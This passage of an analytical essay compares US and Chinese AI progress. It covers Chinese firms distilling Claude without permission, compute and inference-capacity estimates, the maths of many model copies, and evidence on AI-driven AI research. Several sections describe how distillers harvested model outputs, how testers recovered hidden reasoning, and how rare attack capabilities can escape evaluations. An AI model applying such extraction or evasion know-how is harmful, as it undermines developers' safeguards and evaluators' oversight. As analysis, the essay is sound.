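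The total numbers of exchanges are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover very different lengths of time. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek averaged 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot averaged 250,000. Also, not every exchange became training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers to the customers and kept at least some of those answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own models.

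Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's counts, and the company has a commercial and political interest in them because it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls. However, OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. On 8 September the FBI and other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been mining American models since 2024, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Some Chinese models even give their name as Claude or ChatGPT, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a model can learn to do this from the many chatbot answers on ordinary web pages.

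China denies the American accusation, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In private, its position seems more qualified. At meetings in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing definite, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Alibaba did not respond to the state-owned Global Times. In that newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime as a buyer of Claude transcripts.

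Tian is right that the technique is common. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, says that every AI laboratory uses it. The complaint is about distilling another company's model without permission. All three American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, so Toner describes the conduct as a breach of contract. The legal question hardly matters for comparing capabilities, since a student model learns just as much whether or not its developer had permission.

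### What the Institute for Progress estimated

The Institute for Progress credits distillation with halving the lead that America's compute advantage should produce, from about 13 months to 6.5. In the lag formula, each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months to the lead. A sixteen-fold advantage is four doublings, so each adds 3.25 months. The 6.5 months credited to distillation therefore equal two doublings, the same effect as giving Chinese developers four times as much compute.

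According to ChinaTalk, the institute calibrated its estimate of distillation's effect on experiments such as DeepSeek's with R1. Simply subtracting 6.5 months from 13 would be a bad way to measure that effect, because the remainder also includes every other advantage Chinese developers have and any error in the two figures. But the institute's estimate still equals the whole remainder, which leaves nothing for published research, talent or anything else. If those help at all, distillation must be worth less than 6.5 months or the remainder must be larger.

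The 13 months are less certain than they look. They imply that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, and published estimates of algorithmic progress allow very different rates. Keeping the sixteen-fold ratio and the observed lead of 6.5 months gives:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Expected lead | Left to explain | Equivalent saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 14.4 months | 7.9 months | 4.6-fold |
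| 13-fold | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 4.0-fold |
| 30-fold | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 2.5-fold |
| 50-fold | 8.5 months | 2.0 months | 1.9-fold |

An even higher rate of algorithmic progress would explain the observed lead without distillation. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, it would overcome a 16-fold disadvantage in 5.8 to 7.6 months, a range that includes the observed lead. Distillation may still have helped, because MIRI's rate comes from released models, and developers probably trained some of these on stronger models' answers. The rate may therefore already include the savings from distillation.

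The observed lead is uncertain too. Epoch AI found gaps of four to 14 months from 2023 to 2025. If the expected lead is 13 months, a four-month gap leaves nine months to explain, while a 14-month gap means Chinese developers did slightly worse than expected from their compute. Adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased American models to the institute's 6.5 gives a lead of 8.5 months, which leaves 4.5 months to explain, or a 2.6-fold saving.

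The institute's estimate is a reasonable central guess, but "about half the gap" is much too precise a description of what anyone knows.

### Evidence on how much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI looked for cases where distillation had reduced the compute needed to build a model. DeepSeek's distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH score. The difference between the two tests suggests that the saving on any one test is a poor guide to general ability.

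Epoch AI also looked at broader cases. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time. This preference rate is weak evidence, as is Arena's narrow gap between countries, because two models can look alike when most of the questions are easy.

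Epoch AI bases its tentative guess of a several-fold saving on these cases. At 3.25 months per doubling, a twofold saving equals 3.3 months, a threefold saving 5.2 and a sixfold saving 8.4. The institute's fourfold figure is in the middle of that range. However, both estimates rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would.

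Those experiments also differ from what Anthropic describes. DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1's reasoning and was training models smaller than R1. Moonshot and Alibaba want to match the world's best models, using a teacher model whose customers usually see only a summary of its reasoning. However, they have far more answers to train on. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges could have supplied 100 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is 25 times what DeepSeek used. Lambert thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training.

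A Hindustan Times article puts the gap at three to six months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the newspaper that the gap could almost double without distillation.

### What else could explain the small gap

Chinese developers learn a great deal from rivals without using answers from the rivals' models. A team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind published the details. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. According to ChinaTalk, a developer who waits a few months can also often buy the same training data and practice problems for far less money. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that following closely behind is worth more than 6.5 months in total, and that distillation provides only part of this benefit.

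But American companies can read Chinese papers too, and MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If the two Chinese companies could simply copy finished methods, they would need far fewer experiments.

Talent is a second advantage that the compute ratio leaves out. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, although many work in the United States. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a new approach to reinforcement learning, and calls Moonshot's work on teams of agents homegrown. Chan, in testimony to a House committee, says efficiency is central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. He cites Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot designed to run with 4-bit numbers. That mostly makes the model cheaper to run, so it does more to explain China's low prices than to explain its test scores.

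The sixteen-fold ratio already includes rented chips, so they matter only if the institute counted too few of them. If Chinese developers had twice as much compute as the institute assumed, the ratio would be eight, the expected lead would be 9.8 months, and distillation would have to account for about 3.3 months.

Tuning to tests could explain more. On private tests, open-weight models were eight to ten months behind, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If that is the true American lead, only three to five of the 13 months are missing, equivalent to roughly a two- to threefold saving. The two explanations overlap, since Epoch AI suspects distilled models are especially likely to do well on a specific set of tests and worse elsewhere.

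Distillation can easily get too much credit for a model's capabilities, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. A White House adviser said in July that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. But Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have affected only the last weeks of K3's training. Older Claude models may well have contributed more. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent and gaps in the export controls as well as distillation.

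### What happens if access closes

American companies made distillation much harder in autumn 2026. Anthropic reports early evidence that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and expects its countermeasures to cost it perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI hired testers to recover its models' hidden reasoning, and their success rate fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

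A 99 per cent cut may still leave enough exchanges to be useful. It would reduce Alibaba's 151 million to 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. It gives less protection to coding, which is among the skills distillers have wanted most. ChinaTalk points out that a customer who uses a model for programming necessarily sees its code and actions, and can run the code to check that it works.

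If distillation is worth a factor of four and stopped completely, the gap would grow gradually. In the institute's model, a follower that lost the benefit would need 6.5 months of growth in its own compute and methods to return to its present level. During that time the gap would widen by a month every month, and it would then settle at 13 months. If distillation stopped in October 2026, the full effect would appear in about late April 2027. The change would probably be slower in practice, because the developers keep the answers they have already collected, and CNAS notes that other Chinese companies can learn from any Chinese model trained on them.

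Delaying releases would also make followers wait longer to distill new models, but the public gap might not show the effect. Suppose that gap is seven months, and American companies hold every new model back for an extra six. If Chinese developers did not depend on those models at all, the public gap would shrink to one month. If they depended on them completely, their own models would also arrive six months later, so the public gap would stay at seven months while the true gap, counting unreleased models, grew to 13.

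The late-2026 reports do not yet show which of these is closer to the truth. Tom's Hardware, whose nine-month projection assumes that distillation gets harder, cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the new defences. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, too soon after the change for the model to be a fair test. The United States was restricting rented chips at the same time, and said on 16 November that it would tighten the chip rules further. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of the chip restrictions from that of the new defences.

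ByteDance might help to separate the effect of tighter chip rules from that of the new defences against distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly did so partly for fear of the White House and partly because he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. If ByteDance has kept to the ban, only the chip rules should slow it. A growing gap between its models and those of companies that relied on Claude would then be evidence of how much distillation had helped those companies. The comparison would need to allow for ByteDance's chips, since it is much larger than Moonshot or Z.ai.

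## How many copies a developer can run, and how they are used

A follower that has learned from a leader's answers still has to run its own model on its own chips. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim expected China to match American models that year, but argued that the United States would keep a more important advantage because it owned far more AI chips.

Heim compares AI systems to "virtual employees" who work like remote colleagues. The number an economy can employ depends on its compute, so a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many, in fields from logistics to drug discovery. The extra output strengthens the economy, and the advantage compounds. He also compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many, and each costs more to make. A shortage of chips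 therefore limits a country's total output of AI work more than it limits the quality of its best model.

Heim was too optimistic about China's models, which were still months behind in 2026. That strengthens his case, because the United States then had better models as well as more copies. His tenfold figure looks a little high. A chart in the same essay gives the United States 77 per cent of total compute and China 12 per cent, a little over six to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, or about seven to one.

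### From chips to copies

Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, but a running copy occupies chips that could be doing something else. Heim's argument therefore brings back the force count, with running copies as the units and chips as the limit. If *T* is the total number of tokens per second that a developer's chips can produce with a given model, and *r* is the number each copy needs, then:

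copies = *T*/*r*

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides both numbers for the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. It assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, and that users want at least 35 tokens per second. Dividing gives the last column:

| Length of each request | Total output per second | Copies |
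|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 20 billion tokens | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 6 billion tokens | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 500 million tokens | 14 million |

The first row describes ordinary chatbot use, and the last is closer to Heim's virtual employees, because an agent working on a large program has to keep a lot of text in context. The same chips can run 40 times as many copies in the first case as in the last, a much larger gap than the one between American and Chinese compute. A claim about how many AI workers a country can run therefore means little unless it specifies the work they do.

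Long requests take more computing power and memory because the chips must process all the input and keep a separate record of it for each copy. But copies can share the weights. The chips read the whole model from memory to produce a token, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6, and one reading can serve hundreds of copies at once. In Epoch's simplified calculation for short requests, a rack of 72 GB200 chips would produce about 1,150 tokens per second for a single copy and about 670,000 in total for 870 copies. Beyond that point, the rack is already calculating as fast as it can, so each extra copy slows the others down. Epoch estimated the rack's output at 400,000 tokens per second after adding a common technique for speeding up output and allowing for the losses seen in 111 real test runs.

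A national total also overstates what any one developer can run, because, as Epoch AI has pointed out, the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference at the end of 2025, roughly 11 per cent of the compute of the chips in the table. If its chips performed as well as those, OpenAI could have run about 60 million copies of Kimi K2.6 on short requests, or 1.6 million on the longest. The real numbers were probably lower, because OpenAI also had older chips.

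The efficiency of the model matters as much as the number of chips. Suppose that side A has ten times as many chips as side B, but B's model is twice as cheap to run:

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 million | 1 million |
| Tokens per second from each chip | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total tokens per second | 10 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 50 | 50 |
| Copies | 200 million | 40 million |

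A has ten times as many chips as B but can run only five times as many copies. If A spends half its chips on research and B only a fifth, A can run 100 million copies and B 32 million, or about three to one. But a model that uses less compute per token may need more tokens to finish a job, as Kimi K3 often did. If B's model needs twice as many tokens as A's, each copy does half as much work, which cancels out the compute saved per token.

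### Why chip totals give the wrong number of copies

H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip does arithmetic. Running an agent also depends on how much memory the chip has, how quickly data moves in and out of that memory, and how fast the chips in a rack exchange results. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for these factors.

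*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the index, explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work. Each request includes 262,000 tokens that the system has already processed and stored, and about 1,000 new ones. On this measure, one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to eight of the older H200s, although the GB300's advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

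Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses the index to compare all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with those sold up to a year earlier. Their capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90 per cent range 4.2 to 5.1), while their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Estimating the growth in AI workers from raw compute would therefore have missed more than half of the increase.

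Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. These chips made up 50 per cent of the world's raw compute by mid-2026 but 73 per cent of its inference capacity. Per unit of raw compute, they could therefore run 2.7 times as many agents as all other chips on average.

This could make the American advantage in copies larger than its advantage in chip count, because export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. As an extreme case, suppose every Blackwell chip is in the United States and all other chips are equally good at inference. The United States, with 72 per cent of raw compute, would have 85 per cent of inference capacity. China, with 10 per cent of raw compute, would have 5.4 per cent. The United States would then have about 16 times China's inference capacity, compared with about 7 times its raw compute.

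The true ratio is probably lower, because Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad and smugglers bring some into China. China also has many H20s, which are much better at inference than you would expect from their H100-equivalents because they have fast memory. Li's totals cover the whole world, so they can't be used to work out how far these effects cancel out.

The index measures what the hardware could do under ideal conditions and doesn't account for software quality. When Epoch checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. If Huawei's less mature software loses more than half, the index would overstate the performance of Chinese chips relative to Nvidia's. The 4.6-fold growth may not last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Epoch expects Nvidia's next platform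 to improve on the GB300 by a factor of only 2.2.

Artificial Analysis counts copies more directly. Its AgentPerf test replays the recorded work of real coding agents on a group of chips and measures how many agents the system can run at once without falling below a set speed. It reports the result per megawatt of measured power, which is useful to outside observers because they can often estimate a site's power. An analyst with a result for Huawei's Ascend chips could multiply it by the 216 megawatts at Horinger to estimate the number of agents, without converting to H100-equivalents.

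### When more copies make up for a weaker model

Numbers are a good substitute for quality when the work consists of many separate attempts and success is easy to recognise. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, which suggests that *p* is about 0.1. At that rate, nine attempts give a 61 per cent chance of at least one success, so nine copies of K3 would do about as well as one copy of the American model that succeeded six times in ten. This estimate of *p* rests on a single success, so the true number of copies needed could be very different.

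K3's failure to complete an attack on any of the 41 browser flaws is harder to interpret. If its true chance of success on each attempt is zero, a million copies would also fail, but if it is one in a thousand, about 900 attempts at a flaw would give a 60 per cent chance of at least one success. That difference matters greatly to an attacker with plenty of chips. A test with a few dozen attempts cannot detect it, so evaluators can easily conclude that a model lacks an ability when it only succeeds rarely.

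The formula also assumes that copies fail independently. Copies of the same model have learned the same things and tend to get stuck in the same places, so extra attempts usually help less than the formula predicts. Someone also has to identify the successful attempt. This is easy for an attack on a computer, which either works or doesn't, but a thousand draft legal opinions are of little use to a client who can't tell which one is right. In Hong's trial, where no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, running ten times as many copies would mostly have given the staff ten times as much work to check.

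Some work cannot be divided. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate the benefit of extra processors, also applies to copies. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and *n* copies can divide the rest equally, the job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If a tenth of a job is sequential, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one copy, 100 copies 9.2 times as fast and 1,000 copies 9.9 times as fast. A side with 1,000 copies would therefore finish the job only 8 per cent faster than a side with 100, though it would get through ten times as many unrelated jobs in the same time. Heim's proportional advantage holds for unrelated jobs, which is a fair description of much office work, but not for a single long project.

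Lanchester's laws are a poor guide to comparing developers by the number of copies they run, because the laws describe units that destroy each other. American copies writing software do not reduce the number of Chinese copies doing the same. Without such losses there is no reason to square the number of copies, and output grows at best in proportion to it. A developer can also restart a copy that fails, whereas Lanchester's equations do not include reinforcements. His assumption that all units on a side are identical does fit better here than it did for soldiers, since copies can be identical.

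Cyber conflict is closer to a battle, because attackers and defenders work against each other. But one successful attack can open a network that thousands of copies are guarding, and one software update can fix a flaw that a thousand attackers have found. The outcome may depend more on who finds the flaw first than on how many copies each side runs.

The number of copies of a weaker model needed to match a stronger one therefore depends on the task. Twice as many copies can match a model that works twice as fast on separate jobs, but no number of copies is enough when the task requires a level of ability the weaker model never reaches. Numbers are also of limited help to China at present, because it has fewer copies as well as weaker models.

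### Whether more copies speed up AI research

Heim included AI research among the jobs that virtual employees would do. If he is right that virtual employees would speed up this research, the side with more copies would build better models sooner, and its lead in quality would grow along with its lead in numbers. The use of AI systems to help build better AI systems is called recursive self-improvement.

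Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how it uses its own models. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into production in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks these figures overstate the gain, because more code is not necessarily better.

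Anthropic also asked agents to work on whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an unsolved problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it in 800 hours of combined work. This is good evidence that copies can do research when people set the problem, but it does not show how much sooner a company with more copies would finish its next model.

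Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is a safety report from October that accompanied one of the company's most capable models. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article about the report, it concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research as a whole. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human work. The share of changes delegated entirely to agents had risen from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September.

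DeepMind also tracked Gemini's progress on an internal index of 92 tests. Before April 2026, Gemini's score rose by 0.091 points a month. Afterwards it rose by 0.118 points a month, which is 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

Google's leaders have sounded more enthusiastic. In October the company's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini was already helping to create the next Gemini. At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was behind the recent leap in the lab's models' abilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He also credited self-improvement with the faster pace of development (Mint, *Google AI models are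 improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026).

The two positions are not quite contradictory. Google released three more models between the October report and the November interview, and AI may have contributed more to those. A 30 per cent increase could also be real even though DeepMind's data are too noisy to confirm it. But neither news account gives measurements from Kavukcuoglu, who was promoting the company's recovery, so the October report is still the better evidence. That report supports at most a modest effect up to September.

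Other signs suggest that the effect is growing. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI, though this measures effort rather than results. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, five points above the previous record and more than the earlier trend predicted, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI, for an October report, that they expected full recursive self-improvement within three to 12 months.

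Even a small acceleration could widen a lead by more than the usual measure shows. Suppose the follower is six months behind, both sides have been improving at the same speed, and AI then makes the leader's progress 30 per cent faster while the follower's stays the same. A year later, the backward-looking gap (the time since the leader was at the follower's current level) has grown from 6 months to 7.4, but the forward-looking gap (the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level) has grown to 9.6.

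The main argument against strong compounding is that researchers need experiments, and experiments need chips. The AI Futures Project's figure of 25-fold faster progress from a thousand times as many researchers implies only 2.9-fold faster progress from ten times as many, if each tenfold increase helps by the same factor. The side with more chips can run more experiments as well as more copies, so the need for experiments helps the follower less than it seems to. But it does limit the leader's freedom to move chips from serving customers to running virtual researchers, because those chips are then unavailable for testing the researchers' ideas.

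The follower also gets some of the leader's gains through published work and distillation. The lead would widen only if the leader made extra discoveries faster than the follower could absorb them.

### Who uses the models

Extra copies are useful only if there is work for them to do. In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide demand was between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grew 3.4-fold. If those rates continue, chips will soon limit how much AI people can use, especially for agents with long requests. That would strengthen Heim's argument. But when there is spare capacity, a country with ten times the chips may leave more of them idle.

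Chinese models look much more widely adopted by some measures than by others, and they look strongest in downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for open-weight models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. *State of AI* (2025), by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, measured tokens instead. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many models, and Chinese open-weight models processed about 13 per cent of its tokens on average over a year, and close to 30 per cent in some weeks.

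Chinese developers look much weaker in users and revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

These figures are compatible because a developer that gives its weights away earns nothing when somebody else runs them. A download may also serve a million people or never be used, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who like to try new models. Tokens are the most useful of these measures for comparing capacity, provided the analyst also knows where the chips are. When an American company runs Qwen, a Chinese model, on American chips, those copies belong to the American side of Heim's count.

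Open weights also weaken one part of Heim's argument, that a shortage of compute would limit China's ability to offer AI services abroad and so gain influence there. A developer that publishes its weights can reach foreign users without supplying any chips, because the users find their own. This makes Chinese models familiar abroad and perhaps gives China influence, although China cannot switch the models off or collect much money for them.

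Ukraine's drones use AI that is far from the frontier but still useful. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio, and often loses the link near the target because of jamming or low ground. Ukrainian developers have added small onboard computers that recognise the target in the camera image and guide the drone over the last stretch. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that this guidance raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Units then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

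If each ordinary drone has a 15 per cent chance of hitting, the formula for repeated attempts gives eight or nine of them about a 75 per cent chance of at least one hit, the same as a single guided drone. Adding a small model on a cheap chip therefore helped about as much as sending eight more drones. The figures come from battlefield experience, not a controlled trial, and the advantage will shrink if the other side learns to hide from the cameras. Russia can also build guided drones. Still, neither a bigger data centre nor a six-month lead in language models would have helped Ukraine much with this task.

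People who think that cheap, widely used models bring power can point to cases like this. They can also cite The Cipher Brief's argument that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, and Furman's view that the economy depends more on how people use AI than on who has the best model. The case also recalls Biddle's finding that an army's methods could matter more than its numbers or equipment. Ukraine had both a pressing need and units that could test a new device within days, which most organisations do not have.

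In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects to treating this kind of success as evidence about the frontier. Qian also thinks many claims about China's advantages in AI come from mistaking the government's stated ambitions for achievements, or from assuming that a few striking examples represent the whole country.

Qian is right that adoption is weak evidence of who can build the next leading model. Millions of downloads of Qwen did not bring Chinese models any closer to Claude on CAISI's tests, and a drone's ability to recognise a tank is no evidence of how well its makers could train a large language model. Adoption does help indirectly, because revenue from customers pays for chips and their problems show developers what to fix. At present this favours the American companies, which have most of the revenue.

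Heim's argument, though, depends on adoption. Ten times as many virtual employees produce ten times as much only if companies have suitable work for them and people who can check the results. A country with fewer copies could get more value from AI if it used them for better purposes, particularly where a small model is good enough. It would have much more trouble catching up in work that needs millions of long-running agents, because the number of chips limits how many it can run.
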